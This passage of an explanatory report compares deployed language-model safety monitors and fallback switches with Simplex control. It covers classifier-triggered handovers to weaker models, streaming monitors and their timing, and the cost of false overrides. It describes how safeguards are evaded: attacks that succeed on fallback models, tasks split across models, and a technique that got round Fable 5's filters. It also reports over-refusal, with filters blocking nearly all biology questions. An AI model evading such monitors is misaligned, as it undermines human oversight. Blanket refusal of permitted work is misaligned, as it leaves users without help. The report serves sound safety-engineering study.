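That kind of switch is the closest deployed counterpart to Simplex. Fable is the advanced controller, a set of classifiers is the monitor, and a less capable Claude model is the fallback. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model to approved organisations as Mythos, with some safeguards removed. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company kept this arrangement in November 2026.

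The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger a switch without typing anything suspicious. The fallback depends on both the subject and the model. The table combines Anthropic's developer guide with two of its help articles, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

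| Model the user chose | Offensive cybersecurity | Biology | Building advanced language models | Extracting the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | A weaker Opus model | No recommended fallback |
| Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | Blocked outright |
| Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | No switch | Blocked outright |

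The cybersecurity column covers requests such as writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a security flaw. On the Opus models, users can still write secure code and scan source code for flaws without a switch. The biology triggers include virology, toxicology and molecular design.

If a classifier blocks the request before any output, the weaker model answers it. If the block comes partway through a streamed answer, the text already on the screen stays there, and the weaker model continues from it without receiving any of the stronger model's private reasoning. The software drops any unfinished tool call. If the answer is not streaming, the software discards the partial text and the weaker model starts over.

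Starting afresh is safer than having the weaker model continue the stronger model's partial output. That output may include a step the weaker model could not have worked out alone, which might let it finish a dangerous task it was too weak to begin.

In Anthropic's apps, a notice explains the switch and a label shows which model answered. Developers get the name of the answering model and a marker where the handover happened. Later requests in the same conversation may go straight to the weaker model without a new marker, although the usage record still identifies it. People who test models could mistake the fallback's answers for the stronger model's, so Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records which model served each request.

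The apps keep using the weaker model until the user switches back by hand. For developers who have turned on Anthropic's automatic fallback, the system keeps a record of the switch for about an hour but may try the stronger model again at any time. Unlike the drone in Slagel and colleagues' work, Anthropic's system has no measurement that shows when it is safe to return, so it relies on the classifiers checking the conversation again. The classifiers may trigger another switch if the conversation still contains the original request, and Anthropic advises users to edit the message before switching back. If users turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead, and they can edit the message or choose a weaker model.

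Some requests get no fallback, mainly those for the model's private reasoning word for word. Anthropic regards these as a way to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When Fable 5 launched, such requests went to Opus 4.8. The developer guide now recommends changing the prompt instead of using a fallback, although the help article for Fable still lists them among requests that may switch models. Users can still ask the model to explain its answer.

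A refusal also stands if every model in the chain declines, if the developer has not set up a fallback, or if the fallback model is overloaded. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity for fallbacks, which otherwise turn into refusals under load. This would be unacceptable in an aircraft, where a Simplex fallback has to be ready whenever the monitor switches to it.

### Why the weaker model counts as safe

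*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives Anthropic's reason, which is that Opus 5 lacks Fable 5's level of biological ability and so cannot help a malicious user as much.

A good argument for this fallback is that anyone can already choose Opus 5 from the menu, so a would-be poisoner whom the software switches from Fable to Opus 5 gains nothing new. The argument requires no proof about how Opus 5 behaves, but it assumes that releasing Opus 5 was acceptable and that the weaker model gets no help from the stronger one. The second assumption can fail in a streamed handover, or when a user gives the harmless parts of a project to Fable and the flagged parts to Opus 5, the kind of misuse that Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt demonstrated with combinations of safe models.

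An episode from June 2026 shows how limited this kind of safety is. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the one working exploit in the researchers' report. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends the request to Opus 4.8. The user may still get the same help there unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. Anthropic considers this acceptable because the tasks were routine defensive work and revealed none of the abilities unique to its strongest model. The switch therefore limits the danger to what weaker models already create, whereas a Simplex fallback is supposed to keep the plant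 safe.

Tests of the monitor alone do not measure the safety of the monitor and fallback together. At launch, Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks. That test withheld blocked answers, so the fallback model, Opus 4.8, never attempted those tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports, citing the system card for Fable 5.1, that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model, the component that was supposed to be safe.

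The larger difference from Simplex is that the fallback model may not answer correctly. Engineers trust an aircraft's secondary controller because it works reliably, but Anthropic chose Opus 5 because its capabilities are limited. Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks Fable about the antidote to a toxin, and the toxicology classifier sends the question to Opus 5. The switch protects the public from poisoners, but it doesn't protect the patient from a wrong dose and probably makes one more likely, because a less capable model now answers a hard question.

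Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal. That must be true for most harmless questions, but it is less clear for the pharmacist, because a refusal would send them to a reference book and a fluent wrong answer might not.

### When the fallback becomes capable too

A fallback model that is safe because of its limited capabilities has to stay limited. Fable 5 launched with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for every visible switch. By August 2026, Anthropic was instead sending biology requests to the newer Opus 5, which it considered capable enough to be useful but too weak to be dangerous in biology.

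It has not made the same change for cybersecurity. Opus 5 is capable enough in cybersecurity to need its own monitor, which passes risky requests down to Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5's abilities in biology have grown enough that it needs classifiers like Fable's, and it falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* does not include Opus 5.5 in its list of models that may take over from Fable 5.1.

One model can thus be a safe fallback in biology and an unsafe one in cybersecurity, and each new generation may become unsafe as a fallback in another field. If Anthropic keeps an old model as the fallback, the drop in quality grows with each stronger release. If it promotes a newer model, it gives flagged users more dangerous help. An aircraft designer does not face this choice, because a better secondary controller makes the aircraft safer.

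### OpenAI's earlier switch

OpenAI used a similar design for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026 and the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The monitor paired a topic classifier with a safety reasoner, as GPT-5.6's does. OpenAI said it would send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) identifies as GPT-5.2.

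The switch could apply to one request or to a whole account. After repeated flags, every request from the account went to GPT-5.2, including those that had nothing to do with security. Control returned to the stronger model when the restriction expired or the user joined a programme that checks identity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that identity matters because a software owner and an attacker might use the same words to ask for the software's vulnerabilities. Anthropic's condition for returning to the stronger model depends on what the conversation contains rather than on who the user is.

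OpenAI was slower to tell users about the switch. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, someone apparently on OpenAI's staff wrote that the company still planned to add notices about rerouting. According to Vaughan, by April the coding tool showed these notices, and the logs recorded which model had answered.

Whether GPT-5.2 was really the less dangerous model depends on the test. In OpenAI's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten of the 11 scenarios that both models attempted, and the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed seven. An outside laboratory, Irregular, found no such advantage:

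| Irregular's cyberattack tests | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 86% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Avoiding detection | 53% | 53% |

The supposedly weaker model did at least as well in all three categories, though the comparison is rough because Irregular ran the two models with different supporting software. OpenAI based its case for calling GPT-5.3-Codex more dangerous mainly on long operations that require many steps. If a fallback is safe only because it is weaker, a company has to show that it is weaker at each kind of attack it is meant to prevent. Here, one set of tests supported the claim that the fallback was weaker, and another did not.

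By June 2026 OpenAI had withdrawn both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, as KenkoGeek (2026) noted on the company's developer forum. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead pauses the answer for a second check. While the user waits, OpenAI may offer to retry the request on a weaker model, but it switches only if the user accepts.

### Stopping or undoing an agent's task

An agent may already have changed something by the time the monitor fires. Suppose an agent is moving 100,000 customer accounts to a new database. It has pointed the company's website at the new database and copied 40,000 accounts when it opens an old security report that contains attack code. A classifier blocks the agent's next response, although the agent has done nothing wrong. Anthropic explains that in its managed service for agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle. If nothing else takes over, the 60,000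 customers whose accounts have not been copied cannot log in.

Switching to a weaker model is better than stopping here, because the weaker model can finish the copying. But if several agents share the job, only the agent that was refused moves to the weaker model, while the others stay on Fable (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*). Two models of different ability are then changing the same database. Bricken and colleagues also note that a block can leave a tool call cut off and unreadable. This prevents a partial command from running, but every earlier command remains in effect.

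The alternative is to undo the work. Databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. If the agent stops before the transaction is complete, the database discards the changes and the old accounts are unchanged. This is the closest available equivalent to a Simplex fallback for language models, because engineers can test and verify the database's behaviour without knowing anything about the agent. It resembles the stored plan in Black-Box Simplex.

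A database transaction can undo only changes to the database. If the agent has emailed 40,000 customers to say that their accounts have moved, cancelling the move makes those emails false. A long transaction can also lock records that customers need, so engineers often divide a migration into smaller batches and keep a backup. But if the operator restores a two o'clock backup at three, the company loses an hour of orders.

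A monitor could also let the current batch finish before stopping the agent. This would be sensible if the alarm concerned an odd file the agent had read, but not if the agent were copying the accounts to a stranger's server. The monitor would therefore need to identify the kind of danger as well as detect it.

The agent is a poor choice for the clean-up. OpenAI found that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across changes a user had made during the task. It trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. An interrupted agent that tries to restore the original state faces the same difficulty, because it has to tell its own changes from everyone else's. Ordinary software that logs each change as it happens can do this more reliably.

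### Handing over to a person

A human reviewer can understand circumstances that no rule describes and can ask the user what they meant. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* recommends human review as a fallback for agents that can take sensitive security actions. The developer's software should check each proposed tool call, deny those outside the agreed task, and hold ambiguous or risky ones for human approval. If no reviewer is available, it should deny the held calls too.

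That default suits an agent that tries to launch an attack program, because waiting does no harm, but it doesn't suit the half-finished migration, because customers stay locked out while the agent waits. The software would need a different default for actions that complete or reverse something already under way.

The evidence on human judgement is also discouraging. The paid testers in Anthropic's Claude Code experiment let most of the dangerous commands through. Most of the requests they were approving were harmless, so a reviewer who sees only a few serious cases might do better, but that reviewer would start in the middle of the task. To rescue the migration, they would have to find out which 40,000 accounts the agent had copied, whether any customers had since changed their details, and which database the website was using.

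Simplex engineers do not assume that a person is the safe component. The automatic system that saved the F-16 over Arizona took control from a pilot who had passed out. The supervisor of an agent running overnight may also be unable to respond, so the operator needs to decide in advance what happens in that case.

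## Whether the monitor can act in time

A fallback prevents harm only if the monitor triggers it before the output becomes irreversible, which happens once a reader has seen the output or a program has executed it. Whether the monitor can act in time depends on when that happens, when the output first shows evidence of harm, and how long the monitor then takes to decide.

In an aircraft, physics sets that deadline, because nobody can pause an aircraft in mid-air while the monitor decides. Text held in a server's memory harms nobody, however long it stays there, so the operator of a language model can set the deadline by choosing when to release the text, though holding it back makes the reader wait. In this respect a chatbot is easier to protect than the machines that Sha's group had in mind.

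### The price of holding text back

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens a second, and a monitor checks the answer in chunks of 40 tokens, taking 200 milliseconds per check. If the text goes straight to the screen and a chunk is harmful from its first token, the reader sees all 40 tokens before the check can start and another 16 while it runs. Up to 56 tokens get through before the monitor stops the stream, enough for a step or two of a set of instructions.

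If the software buffers each chunk until it passes the check, the reader never sees a chunk that fails. But the first text appears after 0.7 seconds, because the model needs 0.5 seconds to write the first chunk and the monitor needs 0.2 seconds to check it. Later chunks need not add to the delay, since the model can write one chunk while the monitor checks the previous one. A 400-token answer then finishes after 5.2 seconds, compared with 5 seconds without buffering. If the model stopped writing during each of the ten checks, the answer would finish after 7 seconds.

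| Chunk size | Most harmful tokens shown without a buffer | Wait for the first text with a buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 32 | 0.4 s |
| 40 tokens | 56 | 0.7 s |
| 160 tokens | 176 | 2.2 s |

Smaller chunks reduce both the exposure and the wait, as long as the monitor can check chunks as fast as the model writes them. In this example, that requires chunks of at least 16 tokens. The model writes a 10-token chunk in 0.125 seconds, which is less than the check takes, so a single monitor would fall further behind with every chunk and the 400-token answer would take over 8 seconds.

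The calculation assumes that the monitor recognises the harm in the chunk where it begins. If the harm becomes clear only three chunks later, even a buffered system has already released 120 tokens. A faster check wouldn't prevent that release, so much of the research on streaming monitors concerns how early they can recognise harm.

### Checking one sentence at a time

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks an answer one sentence at a time, because a single token carries too little meaning for a reliable verdict and a verdict on the whole answer comes too late for a reader who is watching it appear. It holds back each sentence until the monitor, a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters, has approved the answer up to that point. Meanwhile, the guarded model writes the next sentence into a hidden buffer.

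The monitor learned first from complete answers and then from answers cut short at the end of a sentence. In unsafe answers, most of the cuts fell near the sentence where the danger first appeared. On the WildGuardTest test set, a monitor trained only on complete answers caught 61% of the unsafe ones within two sentences, compared with 89% for the monitor also trained on partial answers. A classifier can evidently be good at judging finished text and still be slow to recognise the same harm while the text is being generated.

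Across five test sets, SentGuard flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences. It also wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point, and 15.2% on the worst set. The 90.5% figure is measured from the start of the answer, not from the start of the harm, so an alarm in the second sentence could come after harm in the first or before harm in the sixth.

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, each of which took 36 milliseconds to check. Because the model kept writing during the checks, answers finished 36 milliseconds late at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second. Pausing the model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote chunks slightly faster than the monitor could check them, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds. These figures exclude the wait for the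 first sentence, which must be written before its check can begin. At 80 tokens a second, that takes about an eighth of a second.

A monitor that reads the guarded model's activations can be faster still. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) attaches a module with 20 million parameters that adds less than half a millisecond per token. A model writing 80 tokens a second spends 12.5 milliseconds on each, so the module can check every token without a noticeable delay. It keeps a running memory of risk, which strong evidence overwrites quickly and weak evidence changes slowly. Its average F1 score, which reflects missed hazards and false alarms but not when the alarms occur, was 15.61% higher than the best earlier method's.

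Kelp's training data label whole answers, so Li and colleagues had to assume that an answer starts harmless and may then turn harmful. They train the module to rate the first ten tokens as safe and the last ten according to the label, and they penalise it if its risk estimate falls along the way. The assumption is reasonable because even a harmful answer usually opens with a few neutral words, but this training discourages the module from raising an alarm during the first ten tokens.

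### Forecasting the rest of the answer

A monitor can gain time after the harm appears by using a buffer, or beforehand by using a forecast, and either can substitute for the other. Karnik and Bansal's filter warned 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average, or about a tenth of a second at 80 tokens a second. That would be enough for a monitor that decides in 10 milliseconds, but one that takes 200 milliseconds would still need a buffer.

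*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamGuard, a monitor that forecasts whether an answer will become unsafe. The paper compares it with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a baseline in several of these studies, which was trained to find the first token at which an answer is already unsafe. An answer that has only reached "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a monitor like Qwen3Guard-Stream may pass it. StreamGuard should flag it, because most of the likely continuations are dangerous.

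To create a training example, Kavumba and colleagues cut an answer short, have four language models write four continuations each, and score the 16 results with an existing safety classifier. The target is the average score:

V(x, y) = (1/16) × the sum of O(x, y + continuation) over the 16 continuations

Here x is the user's request, y is the answer so far, and O is a harm score between 0 and 1. If 12 continuations score 1 and 4 score 0, the target is 0.75. A neutral opening such as "The" gets a low target even in an answer that later becomes harmful, so this method avoids BarrierSteer's problem of labelling every part of an unsafe answer as unsafe.

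The continuations come from models other than the one being monitored, and the share of timely alarms depends on which models are used. The share fell from 92.6% to 85.9% when all the continuations came from one small Qwen model, and rose to 93.8% with a small Llama model.

The timing test used 813 unsafe answers in which annotators had marked the unsafe sentence. An alarm was on time if it came by the end of that sentence. The table also compares three ways to turn the continuations' scores into a target. The last column gives false alarms on a separate set of harmless answers that resemble dangerous ones.

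| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, average continuation | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard, worst continuation | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| StreamGuard, mildest continuation | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |

The version trained on the worst continuation comes closest to a Simplex monitor, which assumes the worst about what the advanced controller will do next. It caught more harm, and sooner, but raised 50% more false alarms than the standard version. Waiting for more text can make the monitor's verdict more certain, but a reader may have seen more of the harm by then.

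StreamGuard missed fewer harmful answers than Qwen3Guard-Stream but was late about as often, so its advantage has less to do with timing than the idea of forecasting suggests. The test may be too coarse to show an earlier alarm, because it counts an alarm at any point up to the end of the marked sentence as on time. The marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the answers, so the test contains few cases in which harm develops slowly, where a forecast should help most.

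Without a buffer, the reader may have read almost the whole unsafe sentence even when the alarm is on time. Holding back one sentence would let the same alarm come before any of it appeared. StreamGuard takes only 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision, so a designer could combine it with such a buffer.

### Early alarms and premature ones

Studies disagree about whether Qwen3Guard-Stream fires too late or too early. In tests by Yu and colleagues on WildGuardTest, its 8-billion-parameter version seemed slow, catching only 53% of unsafe answers within two sentences and 67% within six. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 answers and compared its position with the point where each monitor stepped in. They found that Qwen3Guard-Stream and another monitor, SCM, tended to fire before any unsafe content had appeared.

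Fang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, arguing that monitors trained on labels for individual tokens learn to react to suspicious words regardless of context. Their monitor uses no such labels. They start with a classifier built for complete answers, use a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activations into simpler features, and select the features (typically 32) that best separate safe from unsafe examples. The monitor stops the answer when a weighted sum of those features passes a threshold. Its interventions closely followed the points that people had marked.

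The choice of test answers may explain much of the conflict. Fang and colleagues selected answers whose unsafe passages were easy to locate, which probably favoured explicit wording. A monitor that reacts to particular words would fire early on such answers, but late or never on answers that express the same harm indirectly.

An alarm before the first unsafe token might be a correct forecast rather than a premature alarm, since all 300 answers did become unsafe. Kavumba and colleagues would count such an alarm as a success. Telling a good forecast from a reaction to a keyword requires testing the monitor on harmless answers that sound dangerous at first.

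Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *FreoStream*. They used several monitors to guard GPT-4o and gave it harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The system wrongly refused 28.37% of these requests with the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream and 11.41% with the 8-billion-parameter version. This supports Fang and colleagues' suspicion that many of the early alarms are mistakes, although the larger version makes far fewer.

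FreoStream keeps the small monitor as a fast first check and adds a slower second one. When the monitor flags an answer, a second copy of the monitor with extra training predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer, and makes its own judgment. The software stops the answer only if both checks find it unsafe. Wrongful refusals fell from 28.37% to 7.20%, and successful jailbreaks fell from 17.18% to 12.51%.

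The reasoning step reduced wrongful refusals, and better training of the fast alarm reduced successful jailbreaks. Without the reasoning step, wrongful refusals went back up to 28.71% but slightly fewer jailbreaks succeeded (12.03%), as one would expect of a second check that can cancel an alarm but never raise one.

In FreoStream, the guarded model keeps generating text while the second check runs. Wang and colleagues report that this keeps the total time close to that of the original monitor, but they do not measure how much harmful text a reader would receive before the second check finishes. If text is shown immediately and the model generates 80 tokens a second, a check that takes two seconds lets another 160 tokens through. OpenAI's system for GPT-5.6 avoids this by withholding text during its second check.

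Frequent checks make false alarms more likely, because each check can raise one. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless chunks and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 7.7% of harmless answers that have 16 chunks. If it checked each of 160 tokens instead, at the same error rate, it would interrupt 55% of them. Successive checks of one answer are far from independent, so the real increase is smaller, but a monitor that checks every token still needs a much lower error rate per check. Kavumba and colleagues reduce false alarms by acting only after two unsafe verdicts in a row, which delays the intervention by one token.

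### What commercial services offer

Cloud providers let their customers choose between waiting for a scan and exposing users to unscanned text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes for Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models. The default, synchronous mode buffers one or more chunks of the response and scans them before the user receives them. Asynchronous mode sends each chunk immediately and scans it in the background, then blocks later chunks if it finds a violation. AWS warns that inappropriate content may appear before the scan finishes. Asynchronous mode also cannot mask sensitive information such as a phone number, presumably because the user would already have received it.

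For Bedrock's agents, the developer can set how much text accumulates before the filter runs. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) gives a default of 50 characters, about eight words and often less than a sentence. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks.

Azure OpenAI, the service through which Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, also buffers text by default and offers an asynchronous filter without a buffer. The asynchronous filter flags a violation within about 1,000 characters. At roughly four characters per token, that is 250 tokens, or about three seconds of text at 80 tokens a second. If a customer turns the buffer off, a reader may therefore see a long paragraph of harmful text before the stream stops.

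OpenAI's toolkit for developers adding their own checks has the most cautious default. According to OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, it holds back the entire output until every check has finished. The alternative checks only the request before it starts showing text, and the documentation labels it "Fast but Less Safe".

All three companies thus treat holding text back as normal, which suggests that the wait is tolerable in many applications. It is harder to tolerate in spoken conversation, where a pause of a second or more before each reply is noticeable.

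Under OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6, most of the delay falls on a minority of requests. OpenAI warns users that an additional check can slow a response but doesn't say by how much. If an account has recently sent many risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, the checks may temporarily apply to all its requests, so a security researcher may also wait longer for answers to unrelated questions. New risky activity can extend that period.

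### Checking an agent's actions before they run

An agent's output becomes irreversible when a tool executes it, or somewhat later if the effect can still be undone. Checking each tool call before it runs is equivalent to using a buffer. But an agent usually needs the result of one call before it can choose the next, so the check cannot overlap with useful work as it does in a chat, and the delays add up. OpenAI's monitor for Astra avoids these delays by running alongside the agent, but it can stop only later actions.

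Suppose a task takes 300 tool calls. A check of 0.2 seconds before each call adds one minute, which hardly matters in a task that lasts hours. A check that reasons for five seconds adds 25 minutes. If a fast check screens every call and sends a tenth of them to the slow one, the total delay is three and a half minutes. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and it also exempts actions that only read files or that the user can easily reverse.

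Exempting reversible actions is sensible because the deadline for them comes later. If an agent edits a file and the software keeps the old version, a monitor can examine the edit while the agent continues, and restore the file if necessary. The operator can sometimes postpone the deadline for other actions. For example, an email program can hold outgoing messages for a minute so that a monitor can read them while the agent works on something else. This doesn't work if the agent needs an immediate reply.

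For an agent, waiting can also be dangerous in itself, though it seldom is in a chat. An agent shutting out an intruder, for example, loses data with every second of delay. Agents therefore tolerate delay less well than chats but better than aircraft.

### Keeping fallbacks open while a slow monitor decides

Robotics researchers have studied cases where the best available monitor is too slow and the machine can't stop. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) let a language model decide what a drone should do in an unfamiliar situation, such as finding its landing site on fire. The model takes seconds to reason, and by the time it answers, the drone may have flown too far to carry out the answer.

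The AESOP system first uses a small model to compare what the drone observes with records of normal flights. This takes about a twentieth of a second on the drone's computer. If nothing in the records is similar enough, AESOP raises an alarm and sends a description of the scene to a larger model. The larger model chooses whether the drone should continue or head for one of several recovery regions, such as a field or a car park, where it can land.

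The planner makes sure that these choices remain open. At every step before an alarm, it plans the normal route together with a route to each available recovery region. It requires all the recovery routes to share the same commands for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the larger model may take to answer. After an alarm, the procedure is as follows:

1. The drone follows the shared part of the recovery routes, which usually means slowing down.
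2. The larger model reasons about the scene.
3. When the answer arrives, the drone either returns to its normal route or takes the branch that leads to the chosen region.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if a feasible plan exists at the start, the drone always stays within its safety limits and has at least one recovery region within reach. If the larger model chooses a region, the drone arrives there within a fixed time of the alarm. The proof requires a correct model of how the drone moves and an answer from the larger model within K steps.

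In one simulated flight, the alarm came at 2.5 seconds and the larger model answered 1.3 seconds later, within the 1.5 seconds the planner allowed. With this planner, the drone reached the chosen region in all 500 simulated scenarios. An earlier planner that kept a recovery route available but did not account for the reasoning delay succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that looked for a route only after detecting danger succeeded in 15%. All three planners received the larger model's decision, so the difference came from whether the drone could still act on it.

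The guarantee covers only the drone's ability to carry out the decision, so the model can still decide wrongly. In a separate test with descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. The time limit also matters in practice. With the physical drone, GPT-3.5 took an average of 3.1 seconds to reason about a scene and GPT-4 took 18.9, so Sinha and colleagues used the faster model and gave the drone a zone where it could hover. They left open what the system should do if an answer comes too late.

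A software agent could follow the same rule by continuing only with actions that leave every fallback available. In the earlier example of moving customer accounts, the agent could keep copying records while a slow monitor examined a suspicious file, provided the old database stayed intact and up to date. It would have to wait for the verdict before deleting the old accounts or emailing customers. The fast alarm would still have to indicate the kind of danger, because copying can't be undone if the records are going to a thief's database.

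## What false overrides cost

A monitor that acts early has to act on weaker evidence, so it interrupts more harmless work. The share of its interruptions that are mistaken depends largely on how rare harmful use is.

### When nearly every session is harmless

Suppose a model handles a million sessions, 100 of which are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It makes 95 correct overrides and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one override in 100 is correct. That share, the monitor's precision, is low because harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by almost 10,000 to one. Catching every harmful session would add only five correct overrides. For half of its overrides to be correct, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless session in 10,500.

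A slower check of the flagged sessions can remove most of the mistakes. If it confirms 98% of the correct flags and 5% of the false ones, about 93 correct overrides and 500 false ones remain. Precision rises from 0.9% to 16%, but the system misses two more hazards. The final version of Anthropic's weapons filter refused one request in 2,000 in its trial on real traffic, or 500 in a million. If harmful requests were as rare as in this example, at least 400 of those refusals would have been mistakes.

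Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for the guardrail vendor Enkrypt AI, argue in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* that reducing the harm a guardrail lets through necessarily makes the system less useful, for example through more false alarms or longer delays. That is true of false alarms when a company only moves one classifier's threshold, but a better classifier can both miss less harm and raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic's exchange classifier did both compared with the older pair of classifiers, though it needed more computing power.

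### False overrides in long tasks

Even a very low error rate adds up when an agent's actions need many checks. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false override and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 200 checks is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ = 18%

If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false override in 1,000 checks of harmless actions is 63%. To keep that chance below 1% over 200 checks, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 20,000.

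Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a classifier tends to react to a subject or a style of work. At a false override rate of 0.1% per check, a 200-check task averages 0.2 false overrides. The average would be the same if 2% of tasks had ten false overrides each and the rest had none. Far fewer tasks would be interrupted than if errors were independent, but people who specialise in the affected kind of task could hardly use the agent.

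The harm from a false override also depends on how long the fallback stays in control. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which finish the job. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is closer to a recovery controller when it pauses an answer for a second check and then continues. Anthropic's apps are closer to a reversionary controller, because the weaker model keeps answering until the user switches back. If a false override comes at a random point in a long task and the user doesn't switch back, the weaker model does half the work on average.

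### When an override is worth its cost

A simple rule combines these costs with the risk of harm. Let p be the probability that an output is harmful, given everything the monitor has observed. Let C be the cost of a false override and L the loss that a correct one prevents. Overriding has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and letting the output through has an expected cost of pL. The monitor should therefore override when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

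p > C / (C + L)

Suppose refusing a harmless request costs the user $10 in lost time, and refusing a harmful one prevents $990 of damage. The threshold is 10/(10 + 990), or 1%. In the example of a million sessions, a flag from the first monitor means a 0.94% chance of harm, which is slightly too low to justify a refusal. If the slower check confirms the flag, the chance rises to 16%, well above the threshold.

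A milder fallback lowers C, so it justifies an earlier override. If switching to a weaker model costs a harmless user only $1, the threshold falls to 1/991, or about 0.1%, and the first flag alone justifies the switch. The weaker model may also prevent less harm. If it prevents only half the damage, L falls to $495 and the threshold rises to 0.2%, still well below 0.94%. The same reasoning supports GPT-5.6's design, in which a quick alarm only pauses the text and a block requires the second check.

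The rule is harder to apply to the worst dangers. A classifier's score of 0.9 doesn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of harm, so the company has to convert scores into probabilities using real cases, which are rare. It also has to estimate L. If C is $10, the threshold is about one in 100,000 for a loss of $1 million and one in 100 million for a loss of $1 billion. A company that fears a biological attack could justify blocking almost any question about biology, and Anthropic did roughly this when it launched Fable 5.

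### Fable 5's broad filters

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to a company figure reported by CMOtech UK, a technology news site. Anthropic said it had tuned its filters conservatively and that they would catch some harmless requests.

Anthropic later explained that it deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. It calls this zone a safety margin and had made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do harm. The margin serves the same purpose as the extra distance in the braking example, although no formula gives its size.

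In biology, the safety margin covered nearly the whole subject. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model the day after the launch, but got a normal answer later that week. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

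The filters could interrupt under 5% of sessions on average and still block almost all sessions in one field. If 4% of sessions concern biology and the filters interrupt all of them, along with 0.5% of the others, the overall rate is 4.5%.

Independent testers found this kind of concentration. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, collects their results. Vals AI, a testing company, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, an academic test of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Fable 5 must have refused more than a third of the questions. Its rank on that test dropped from second to 94th.

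On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks. Sometimes it switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and testers had to search separate logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 17.6% of those that involved a switch, although the two groups may have differed in difficulty. The false overrides were therefore a problem even for people who never used the model, because outsiders could not fully measure what a powerful new system could do.

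### Hidden overrides and the August correction

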